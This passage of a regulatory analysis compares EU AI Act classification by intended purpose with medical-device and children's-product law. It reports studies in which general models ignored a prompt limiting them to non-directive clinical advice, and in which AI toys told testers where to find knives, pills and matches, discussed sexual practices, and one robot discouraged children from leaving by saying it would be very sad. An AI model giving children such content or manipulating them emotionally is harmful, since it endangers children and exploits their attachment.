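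BSA has a stronger case when it asks the Commission to delete the words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Foreseeability is part of the definition of misuse, and the Commission itself says that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. If a use can become part of the intended purpose because the provider could have foreseen it, general-purpose systems largely lose the distinction between intended purpose (Article 3(12)) and foreseeable misuse (Article 3(13)), although the Commission keeps that distinction for tender software.

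The drafting history also supports BSA's position. In 2022 the Council proposed to cover systems that may be used for high-risk purposes and to disregard exclusions made in bad faith. Neither rule is in the final Act, so a court might conclude that the Commission was trying to use guidance to restore rules the legislature had dropped. The Commission could reasonably reply that the definition of intended purpose expressly includes promotional materials, so a provider that advertises an assistant for every task in a business has arguably specified hiring as a use, even if it never mentions hiring.

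### Provider or user

Many companies object that the customer decides what a general-purpose system is for. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a reply to the Commission, argues that any customer who uses such a system for a high-risk purpose modifies its intended purpose and should be responsible for the result, since the supplier may be unable to monitor or control that use effectively. BSA therefore wants an assistant to stay outside the high-risk category if its provider clearly presents it as not designed for specific high-risk uses. It also asks for examples of contractual limits that would satisfy the Commission. Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026) reports that business groups worried more generally that the guidelines would bring general-purpose AI into the high-risk category.

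The Commission published its draft before these replies, but readers can infer its reasoning from the text. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider specifies, so a customer's plans are not part of the test. The provider must also classify the system before releasing it. If classification waited for the customer, nobody would have to do the testing and documentation that the Act requires before a high-risk system reaches the market.

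That is a good argument against a provider that advertises to recruiters, because its advertising helps bring about the use, but it is less persuasive against one that has never mentioned them. DLA Piper notes that the draft otherwise largely leaves the burden with whoever determines and directs a specific high-risk use. Paragraph 12 is hard to reconcile with that principle when the provider has only sold a versatile product.

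### An HR manager and 200 CVs

Suppose an HR manager at a haulage company pastes the CVs of 200 applicants for a warehouse supervisor job into a general assistant and asks for the best twenty. The company has a business subscription, and the assistant has no hiring feature. Evaluating candidates is a listed use, and the exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply because the assistant profiles the applicants. If the high-risk rules applied today, someone should have the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the requirements.

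According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or another third party becomes the provider and takes on those duties under Article 25(1) if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The rule on changes of purpose, Article 25(1)(c), expressly includes general-purpose systems and applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. So the haulage company's position depends on what the assistant's provider has written.

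| The provider's materials | Status on release under paragraph 12 | Who has the provider's duties for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Present the assistant as suitable for any task, with no exclusions | High-risk | The assistant's provider |
| Exclude hiring in the terms but advertise to recruiters | High-risk | The assistant's provider |
| Clearly and consistently exclude all listed uses | Not high-risk | The haulage company, if pasting in CVs changes the intended purpose; otherwise nobody |

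When the assistant is already high-risk, the haulage company is a deployer with lighter duties, such as overseeing the system and telling applicants about it. The case is harder when the provider has consistently excluded this use. The provider specifies the intended purpose, and pasting in CVs doesn't change the provider's documents. On a literal reading, the manager has misused the assistant without changing its intended purpose, so Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply and nobody has the provider's duties.

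On BSA's reading, the haulage company becomes the provider. This reading gives the rule a wider application and fits its mention of deployers, who usually change a system's purpose by using it differently. But it would also give a haulage company a software maker's duties because of one afternoon's work by one employee, possibly without the company's knowledge. It might be sensible to distinguish a single improvised prompt from a tool the company has set up for repeated use, for instance by saving instructions for ranking applicants and sharing them with all its recruiters, but the text of Article 25 doesn't do so.

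CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, also asked the Commission to specify when a deployer who changes a system's purpose takes on a provider's responsibilities. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, adds that AI systems change frequently, so the question of who is responsible after a change will come up often.

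Neither party could carry out all the duties well alone. The assistant's provider can run thousands of tests with CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and can train the assistant to refuse such requests or add a warning. But the provider doesn't know what the job requires or whether the manager will read the other 180 CVs, and it may never see the conversation.

The haulage company knows those things, and it alone decides whether to follow the ranking. But it can't inspect the training data, and it can learn very little about bias from one vacancy. Suppose half of the 200 applicants are women, and the assistant's top twenty contains eight women and twelve men. If sex had no influence on the ranking and the two groups were equally qualified, a split at least that uneven would still occur almost half the time. The company could test the assistant with altered names, but the provider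 could run that test once for all its customers.

Article 25 partly deals with this gap. When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The haulage company would therefore take on the provider's duties without being owed any help by the assistant's maker.

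### Linked agents

Suppose the haulage company replaces the pasting with three agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps). The first copies information from CVs into a table, the second ranks the candidates, and the third books interviews. On their own, the copying and booking agents would probably be exempt as narrow procedural tools.

But the Commission's rule against splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules expressly covers agents that coordinate through linked actions. The copying agent feeds the ranking, so it becomes part of a high-risk system. The booking agent could remain exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and has no influence on who is chosen. It would lose that exemption if it offered interview slots in order of rank and stopped when the week was full, because it would then help decide who gets an interview.

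If a single vendor sells the three agents as a recruitment package, that vendor is the provider. The answer is less clear if the haulage company links agents from three vendors itself. The company then creates the high-risk combination, which suggests that it is the provider under Article 25. BSA worries that the maker of the copying agent would also take on high-risk duties because of a combination it neither built nor knew about.

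The draft supports this worry better than it supports BSA's claim about capability. Under paragraph 90, an otherwise exempt component "will still be classified as high-risk" if it forms part of such a system. The Commission could remove the problem by classifying only the combination and naming whoever assembled it as the provider. BSA also complains that "material influence" has no reliable boundary and could extend to an entire business process. This complaint seems fair, since a small change in how the booking agent hands out slots is enough to change its classification.

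A single general-purpose agent is even harder to classify. Told to fill the supervisor vacancy, it might find a CV reader, write its own scoring program and email the candidates. The rule on linked systems works for a process that someone has designed, but nobody has designed this one when the provider has to classify the agent. The provider would therefore have to return to paragraph 12, where the classification depends on how broadly it has advertised the agent and how consistently it has excluded hiring.

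## How medical devices are classified by intended use

The dispute over paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines is partly about whether a company that knows about a use also intends it. Medical device law also classifies products by intended use, so regulators have had to answer that question for decades.

In the United States, a product's intended use first determines whether it is a medical device. The legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It therefore includes scalpels but not kitchen knives, even if they are equally sharp.

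### Classes I to III

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each device into one of three classes. Class I is for low-risk products such as tongue depressors, class II for moderate-risk ones, and class III for high-risk products such as pacemakers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), general duties such as reporting adverse events apply to all three classes.

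The classes differ mainly in what a maker has to show before sale. Many class I devices need no review. The maker of a class II device usually files a "510(k)" notification, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. A class III device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route called de novo classification.

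By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined the 952 devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 and found that 925 had come through the 510(k) route and only four through premarket approval.

The 510(k) route mostly tests similarity to an older product, so a device can be authorised without anyone having shown that it benefits patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an analysis of FDA clearances up to December 2025, found registered prospective trials for only 34 devices and studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions for only three.

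### What counts as intent

The FDA determines a device's intended use from the maker's "objective intent". Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), evidence of that intent can include labels, advertising and oral statements, as well as the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The AI Act defines intended purpose more narrowly, based on what the provider specifies in its materials.

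Under the regulation, if a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose it has neither labelled nor advertised, that knowledge can also be evidence that it intends that use. But a firm with an authorised device is not considered to intend a new use solely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. Without this exception, a firm could get into legal trouble just by learning that doctors were using its adult scanner on children.

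The exception may not protect the maker of a general assistant. It covers health care providers' use of devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from notification. The assistant is neither authorised nor exempted, and the person who asks it about chest pain is often the patient. The regulation's wording would allow the FDA to treat the maker's knowledge of such questions as evidence of medical intent, but does not require it to, and the FDA has recently moved towards giving claims more weight.

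*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes a warning letter that the FDA sent to WHOOP, whose fitness wearable estimated blood pressure. WHOOP presented it as a wellness product, but the FDA argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. By that reasoning, the product's function was enough to show a medical purpose.

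FDA took nearly the opposite position in *General Wellness*, guidance it issued in January 2026. A non-invasive product that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker intends it only for wellness, makes no claim of clinical accuracy and doesn't use it to guide treatment. The product may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse users, who would learn that they should seek advice but not why.

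A maker's claims matter less when the technology itself is hazardous. The FDA's wellness policy excludes products that are invasive or implanted, or that may be unsafe without specific controls. It excludes a neurostimulation product even if the maker claims only that it improves memory. But the FDA's examples are physical hazards, such as lasers and radiation, and they give little guidance on a chatbot that might hurt someone through bad advice.

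### The IMDRF matrix and Europe's Rule 11

For software, regulators have tried to define more precisely how intended use relates to risk. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) refers developers to a 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The framework sorts software into four categories, from I (the lowest) to IV, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the patient's care. The output may treat or diagnose, drive clinical management (for example, by identifying who needs attention first), or only inform it.

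| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A program that reads brain scans from patients with a suspected stroke and identifies a blocked artery, so that doctors can decide on treatment, is in category IV because it diagnoses a critical condition. An app that summarises a diary of mild headaches for a doctor to read at the next appointment only informs care for a non-serious condition, so it is in category I. If the stroke program only moved suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, it would be in category III, even if it used the same model.

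The headache app would stay in category I even with ten million users, because the matrix doesn't include how many people use a device. Vulnerability has some influence, since the IMDRF counts a fragile target population, such as children, among the signs of a critical situation. But here too, the target population is the one the maker intends.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger to the patient. All other software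 is in class I.

Rule 11 classifies software by how bad the harm could be, but not by whether the software drives a decision or only informs it. Even software that gives a doctor modest help with a minor diagnosis is therefore in class IIa or higher, and an independent "notified body" has to assess it. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that the rule has moved most medical software into higher classes, including most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. This also affects classification under the AI Act, whose product route into the high-risk tier depends on the same independent assessment.

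The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would put some of this software in lower classes, which would often remove the need for a notified body. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, a Commission official said the aim was to match classes more closely to clinical risk. The proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the proposal was still going through the European Parliament in March 2026.

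The new wording relies on terms also used in the matrix, such as "inform" and "drive". The industry association COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that these terms are too open to interpretation. The objection has some merit, because a summary that leaves out one treatment option can steer a doctor as effectively as an explicit recommendation.

### Software that advises doctors

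US law exempts some medical software from device rules altogether. Since 2016, software that supports clinical decisions has not counted as a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
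4. It allows the professional to check the basis of a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products.

The FDA relaxed its reading of the criteria in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. Doctors probably won't have time to check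 such an urgent recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance leaves unclear how far ahead a program must predict to escape review.

A general-purpose model could fail several of these criteria, for instance by interpreting a photograph of a mole for a patient. But failing them would not by itself make the model a device, because the criteria only exempt software from a definition that already requires a medical purpose. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the UK regulator, the MHRA, concluded that a model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only towards general purposes and makes no medical claims. A model that its developer adapts or advertises for medical use probably is a device.

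### A test with two general models

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether general models would avoid device-like advice if a prompt instructed them to. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in 2025, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

The researchers tested the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Their prompt, based on FDA guidance, required each model to support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and warned against specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, especially in time-critical cases. They then asked each model about preventive care and about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they asked for help while posing as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They used scenarios from five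 specialties and ran each five times, for 25 answers per model to each type of request.

| Request | Device-like answers, GPT-4 | Device-like answers, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3's result of zero for preventive care slightly understates how often it produced device-like advice. In four of the 25 cases, it began to give such advice and then replaced the text with a refusal.

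The instruction was not enough to keep either model within the criteria in an emergency. It may still have helped, but the researchers didn't run the same requests without it, so there is no way to tell from the study by how much. Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones may follow such a prompt better.

Perfect compliance may not have been desirable, because some of the device-like advice, such as giving epinephrine for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), is what a bystander should follow. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own table, where Llama 3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose.

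The FDA's 2026 changes would not stop the emergency answers from counting as device-like, because the agency still treats time-critical advice as a device function. But a model's classification depends on its intended use, so device-like output doesn't automatically make it a device. A maker can disclaim medical use while its model gives treatment instructions.

### Chatbots for mental health

The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. The chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's meeting summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The committee considered only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental-health conditions.

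The FDA asked a committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, then varied its intended use. The committee thought the risk would rise if diagnosed patients could get the chatbot without a prescription, rise again if it diagnosed people by itself, and be highest if it diagnosed and treated several conditions. For users up to age 21, members wanted much stronger evidence, including large trials with young patients, and they were very uneasy about any use without a clinician. Regulators can make these distinctions for a single chatbot under device law because each version has a stated purpose and patient group.

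Several public speakers were more worried about the products that the chair had excluded. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, academic researchers, said that people widely use general models for mental-health support, and presented evidence of unsafe answers to prompts about delusions and suicide. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that wellness tools can't be reliably separated from medical devices, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, disagreed, arguing that well-designed wellness products can remain low-risk under the existing rules.

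Under the FDA wellness guidance, a company may claim that its product helps people manage stress, but a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder is a medical claim. The company may mention anxiety if it claims only that tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. Two chatbots could therefore hold the same conversation with the same distressed person and have a different legal status because of one sentence in an app store listing. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot that functions like a therapist should be subject to medical regulation.

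The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients. This status offers priority in review but is not permission to sell.

### Children and off-label use

An intended use can specify the patients as well as the purpose, for example adults with a suspected stroke. But US rules on device labels, unlike those on drug labels, contain no instructions about age. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 565 of the 948 usable statements of intended use for AI devices (about 60%) didn't mention age. Only 42 of all 952 devices (4.4%) were specifically labelled for patients under 18, and five distinct products were exclusively for children.

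An earlier count by Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a higher figure, with 149 of 876 devices (17%) labelled for children. The difference is probably because Zapotoczny and colleagues separately counted 102 devices with labels such as "patients of all ages". Adding those to their 42 gives 144, close to the earlier count.

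A label that includes children doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the device on them. Of the 149 devices that Brewster and colleagues found, public documents showed that 28 had been validated on data that included children and 22 only on adult data. For the remaining 99, it was unclear from the documents whether the data included children. Some makers may have run tests that they didn't disclose, so these figures cover only what a doctor can find out.

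Off-label use means using a device in a way it is not authorised for, such as treating a child with an adult device. Doctors may generally do this, and Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) describes it as already widespread in paediatrics, where most devices and drugs lack specific authorisation for children. The alternatives can be worse, and *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* lists older and less effective devices, or treatment without a device.

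An algorithm that learned from adults can fail on children without visible signs. Baylor College of Medicine gives the example of an algorithm for thyroid nodules in adults that had very low specificity in children, meaning it flagged many harmless nodules as suspicious. The American College of Radiology describes a device for patients aged 18 and over that performed poorly in children under two.

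Many device labels don't mention age, so it isn't clear whether using those devices on a child is off-label. Makers also have some reason to leave age out. The median FDA review took 162 days for devices labelled for children and 134 days for the others, although the two groups also differ in medical specialty. By leaving age out, a maker can avoid questions about children and still sell to children's hospitals, much as the maker of an AI assistant can exclude hiring in its terms and still keep recruiters as customers.

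### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Classifying by intended use works fairly well for medical devices because makers usually have to claim a use to sell them. No hospital would buy stroke software from a company that refused to say it detected strokes, and saying so brings the product under FDA rules. But people use general assistants for medical purposes even when the maker claims no medical use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models come with statements against clinical use, while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions.

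Under device law, regulators can also correct some mistakes after a product is on sale. Makers must report adverse events, and the FDA can move a type of product to a higher class, as it did in 2014 with sunlamps for tanning. Zapotoczny and colleagues list 136 recalls for the 952 AI devices, although the subgroups in their table add up to far fewer.

These corrections mainly reach products that the law already treats as devices. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce adverse-event reporting for low-risk wellness products, and device law doesn't require it from makers of general assistants that aren't devices. The agency therefore learns least about the products that its intended-use test misses. If someone stays at home with chest pain because of an assistant's answer, the FDA may never hear about it.

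Device law is also designed for products that stay largely the same after authorisation. For AI devices, Congress has allowed makers to agree a plan for specific changes in advance, so that they don't need a new submission for each one. That suits software that reads medical scans, if its maker wants to retrain it on new data. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general model, because the maker may discover new abilities only after training.

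A general assistant doesn't fit the IMDRF matrix either. It may explain a mild rash and also advise on a possible stroke, so no single category describes it. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes a related problem under the EU regulation. A company must identify and estimate the risks of its device, but even a model it has fine-tuned for one medical task keeps general capabilities beyond that task.

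Weissman and colleagues suggest either finding better ways to hold a model to an approved use or creating a new authorisation for general decision support. They also mention authorising firms instead of individual products, which would remove the need to specify a use for each model. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best way to assess safety and effectiveness across such a broad range of uses, and that it is uncertain how far approving a firm would guarantee that its products work well.

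## Consumer products made for children and products that reach them anyway

The maker of an AI medical device can avoid questions about children by leaving age off the label. That is harder under US consumer product law, where the label is only one of several facts that show whether a product is for children.

### The US definition of a children's product

The U.S. Code defines a children's product as one "designed or intended primarily for children 12 years of age or younger". The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that applies this definition, must consider four factors:

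1. What the manufacturer states about the intended use, for instance on a label, if the statement is reasonable.
2. Whether the packaging, display or advertising presents the product as suitable for children of 12 or under.
3. Whether consumers commonly recognise it as intended for them.
4. The guidelines that CPSC staff publish for determining the age a product suits.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CPSC Approves Final Rule Interpreting "Children's Product"* (2010) explains that the manufacturer's statement has to fit the way people can be expected to use the product, and that it doesn't settle whether the product is a children's product. A company that sells a small rug covered in cartoon dinosaurs can't avoid the definition by printing "for adults" on the back. CPSC's final interpretation of the definition (2010) lists childish decoration, child-sized dimensions and marketing aimed mainly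 at children as common signs of a children's product.

The word "primarily" excludes most household goods from the definition of a children's product. CPSC's proposed *Interpretation of "Children's Product"* (2010) reads the word as "mainly", so a living-room rug remains a general-use product even if a toddler crawls on it every day. The proposal would also have counted foreseeable misuse by children. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the final version counts reasonably foreseeable use "but not misuse".

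Classifying a rug as a children's product changes what its maker must do. According to CPSC's *Children's Products*, the maker of an adult rug certifies that the rug meets the rules based on its own reasonable testing programme. A children's rug must be tested by an accredited independent laboratory, meet the lead limit for children's products, and carry a label that allows it to be traced.

This trigger is easy to apply, since an official can usually classify the rug by looking at it and its advertising. But it ignores how many children a product reaches, so the tier includes a dinosaur rug that sells fifty copies and excludes a plain rug that a million toddlers crawl on.

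### The EU's general safety rule

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer product risks that no more specific EU safety law addresses. Toys, meaning products intended for play by children under 14, have their own law. The regulation requires every product it covers to be safe under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", and has no separate tier for children's products.

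Anyone assessing a product's safety under the regulation must consider which consumers use it, especially the risk to vulnerable ones such as children, older people and people with disabilities. The assessment must also cover products that are not designed for children but that children are likely to use, or that look like something made for them. The maker of a cigarette lighter shaped like a toy car must therefore consider that a child might pick it up.

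In the EU, likely use by children affects what counts as safe, whereas in the United States the intended age group determines a product's tier. The EU's approach covers more products, but it is closer to what Kaplow calls a standard, because a company has to judge for itself how much a child's likely behaviour should change the design.

### High-powered magnets

Magnet sets, a desk toy for adults, are an instructive case. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) describes the typical set as 216 magnetic balls, each 5 mm across, for less than $20. Buyers build shapes with the balls or fiddle with them to relieve stress. Sales became significant in 2009.

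A child who swallows one magnetic ball will probably pass it, but two can attract each other through the walls of the intestine, trap the tissue between them and cut off its blood supply. If the tissue dies and tears, the contents of the gut can leak into the abdomen. Doctors may miss the injury at first because the symptoms resemble those of a stomach virus.

US toy law already dealt with this hazard. The mandatory standard for toys made for children under 14 generally bans loose magnets that are small enough to swallow and have a flux index of 50 or more. The flux index measures a magnet's strength and is the square of its surface flux density (in kilogauss) multiplied by its cross-sectional area (in square millimetres). A 5 mm ball has a cross-section of about 20 mm², so a flux density of 4 kilogauss gives an index of about 314, or roughly six times the limit.

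Recalls of children's toys for breaking the magnet rules became much rarer after 2010, which CPSC takes as a sign that the toy standard worked. But the standard didn't apply to magnet sets, because their makers intended them for people aged 14 and over.

CPSC tried to close the gap with a rule that applied the toy limits to magnet sets regardless of the intended buyer's age. It proposed the rule in 2012, adopted it in October 2014 and put it into effect in April 2015. By then only one US importer and distributor of the targeted sets was left, according to Justia's *Zen Magnets v. Consumer Product Safety Comm'n* (2016). That company, Zen Magnets, had put age restrictions and warnings on its products and restricted how shops could sell them. It challenged the rule in court.

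The Tenth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, struck the rule down by two votes to one. The majority held that CPSC had not explained why injuries were already falling. It also objected that 90% of the incidents CPSC had counted only "possibly" involved magnet sets, and that CPSC had not weighed the sets' value for education and research. The dissenting judge, whom Christophi quotes in Courthouse News, thought the record was sufficient. The majority objected to the evidence, but did not say that CPSC could never restrict an adult product to protect children.

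CPSC unanimously adopted a broader rule in September 2022. It covers any consumer product that has loose or separable magnets and is meant for entertainment, mental stimulation, stress relief or use as jewellery. It exempts toys that meet the toy standard, and products sold only to schools, researchers, professionals or industry for their work.

Hobby groups challenged this rule too, and lost. In *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), the Tenth Circuit accepted CPSC's estimate that injuries from the products it could identify cost society $51.8 million a year, while the rule would cost buyers and sellers $2 million to $35 million. At the top of that range, the rule would have to prevent about two-thirds of the harm for its benefits to match its costs. But CPSC had left out a further $167.9 million of harm from unidentified magnets, many of which were probably of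 the same kind.

### What the injury figures show

CPSC estimated national numbers from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The figures below exclude magnets known to come from other products, such as kitchen magnets. The ranges are rough calculations from CPSC's published sampling errors.

| Period | Rule on adult magnet sets | Estimated cases a year | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
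| 2010–2013 | None | 2,300 | 1,600–3,000 |
| 2014–2016 | Adopted, then in force | 1,300 | 800–1,800 |
| 2017–2021 | Struck down | 2,400 | 1,700–3,100 |

Cases fell by over 40% and then returned to their old level, as one would expect if the rule had kept magnets out of homes. CPSC notes that other researchers found the same pattern in poison centre records. *Esophagogastric Fistula*, a case report, cites a study at one large children's hospital that found more cases in the years after the court's decision.

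But the fall began too early for the rule to explain all of it. CPSC's yearly estimates fell from 2,700 in 2012 to 2,000 in 2013, before the rule was final. Another case report, *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*, cites research that estimated a peak of more than 3,000 in 2012 and a decline of 13% a year from then to 2015. CPSC also counts 2014 as a year with the rule, because it thinks sellers were already preparing to comply.

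Regulators may still have caused the early decline. CPSC was recalling magnet products throughout this period, and nearly all the sellers of the targeted sets had left the market. The figures are therefore better evidence that fewer children swallow magnets when magnets are hard to buy than that the 2014 rule alone caused the decline.

In about 80% of the estimated cases in the table, hospital staff also didn't record what kind of product the magnet came from. Publicity could have changed the numbers too, by making parents quicker to go to hospital. The hobby groups argued in 2025 that children were swallowing more small objects of every kind. The Tenth Circuit replied that the rise in magnet cases had started in 2017, before the general increase.

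In a study of 596 patients at 25 children's hospitals, summarised by CPSC, about 46% needed a procedure such as endoscopy or surgery, and 9.6% had complications such as a perforated gut. The 2025 judgment wrongly states that nearly 10% died. All these patients came to hospital between 2017 and 2019, so the study can't show whether the earlier rule had helped. CPSC's own figures stop in 2021, a year before the current rule took effect.

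### The intended group and the actual one

Of the 1,119 cases of swallowed magnets in CPSC's hospital sample, only 42 (4%) involved someone aged 14 or over. Yet the products hospitals identified most often were sold for that age group or had no sign that they were for anyone younger. Almost everyone who swallowed these magnets was outside the group the makers intended them for.

Labels did not prevent these incidents. In at least 74 of CPSC's 395 more detailed incident reports, the product carried an age label or a warning that it was not for children. Many children got the magnets from relatives or friends, or found them loose, long after someone had thrown away the packaging. Older children held them against their lips or tongues to imitate piercings. Child-resistant packaging would not have helped much either, since it is designed to stop children under five and most of the victims were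 older.

A vulnerability trigger can depend on the group a product is meant for or the group it actually reaches. The US definition of a children's product uses the intended group, which protected children from magnetic toys but not from magnet sets. Britain had a similar gap. *Magnet and button battery ingestion in children*, a study of children admitted to specialist surgical centres, found that magnets continued to injure children despite strict toy laws. The UK had no law on other magnet products at the time.

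The 2022 rule is based on the group the product reaches. CPSC studied who was swallowing magnets, then wrote the rule in terms of the product's purpose and the magnets' strength. A seller can check both without finding out who its customers' children are. The drawback is that the rule also applies to an adult who lives alone and wants a desk toy. Thirteen years also passed between the first significant sales and a rule that survived in court.

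### AI toys

An AI toy is a doll, robot or stuffed animal that holds a conversation by passing a child's words to a language model. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested such toys for U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four but could fully test only three, because one couldn't stay connected to the internet:

- Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio for ages 3 to 12, which has nothing to do with xAI's model of the same name.
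- Miko 3, a small robot for ages 5 to 10.
- Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy with no stated age range, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

The rocket and the robot deflected most questions about dangerous objects, but the robot, when set for a five-year-old user, said where to look for matches. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it also discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the testers hadn't mentioned. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when the testers had selected a model from Mistral, a French company, instead of OpenAI's.

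The robot sometimes discouraged users from leaving. When a tester asked how it would feel if they went away, it answered that it would be very sad. When testers said they wanted to play with their friends, it sometimes started a music video.

Three toys are too few to show how common such answers are, and the same toy may answer the same question differently the next time. The testers were also adults who steered the longer conversations towards sex, and they acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask in the same way.

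Common Sense Media, which reviews children's media, tested three toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, for its risk assessment *AI Toys* (2026). Its researchers set the accounts to ages from 6 to 13 and rated 27% of the toys' answers as unsuitable for children. In a survey by the same organisation, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, though another 33% weren't sure.

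Common Sense Media concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents report, which may be true, since parents don't hear every conversation. But its researchers deliberately asked about sensitive topics, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary child would hear an unsuitable answer.

### The model's developer

OpenAI told PIRG before the report came out that it doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models, and that its policies require companies building on them to keep minors safe. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy after publication for breaking those policies. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy stopped selling all its products during a safety audit, but according to Moneywise, Kumma was back on the market shortly afterwards.

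PIRG soon found another example, a talking bunny from Alilo, which makes products for children up to the age of six. An Ars Technica article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025), describes PIRG's test of the bunny, which Alilo advertised as using GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model.

In March 2026 PIRG examined how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. Its researchers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and none of the four companies asked substantive questions about what the researchers planned to build, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Anthropic did ask, including whether the product was for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG still built a simulated teddy bear for children on Anthropic's platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's.

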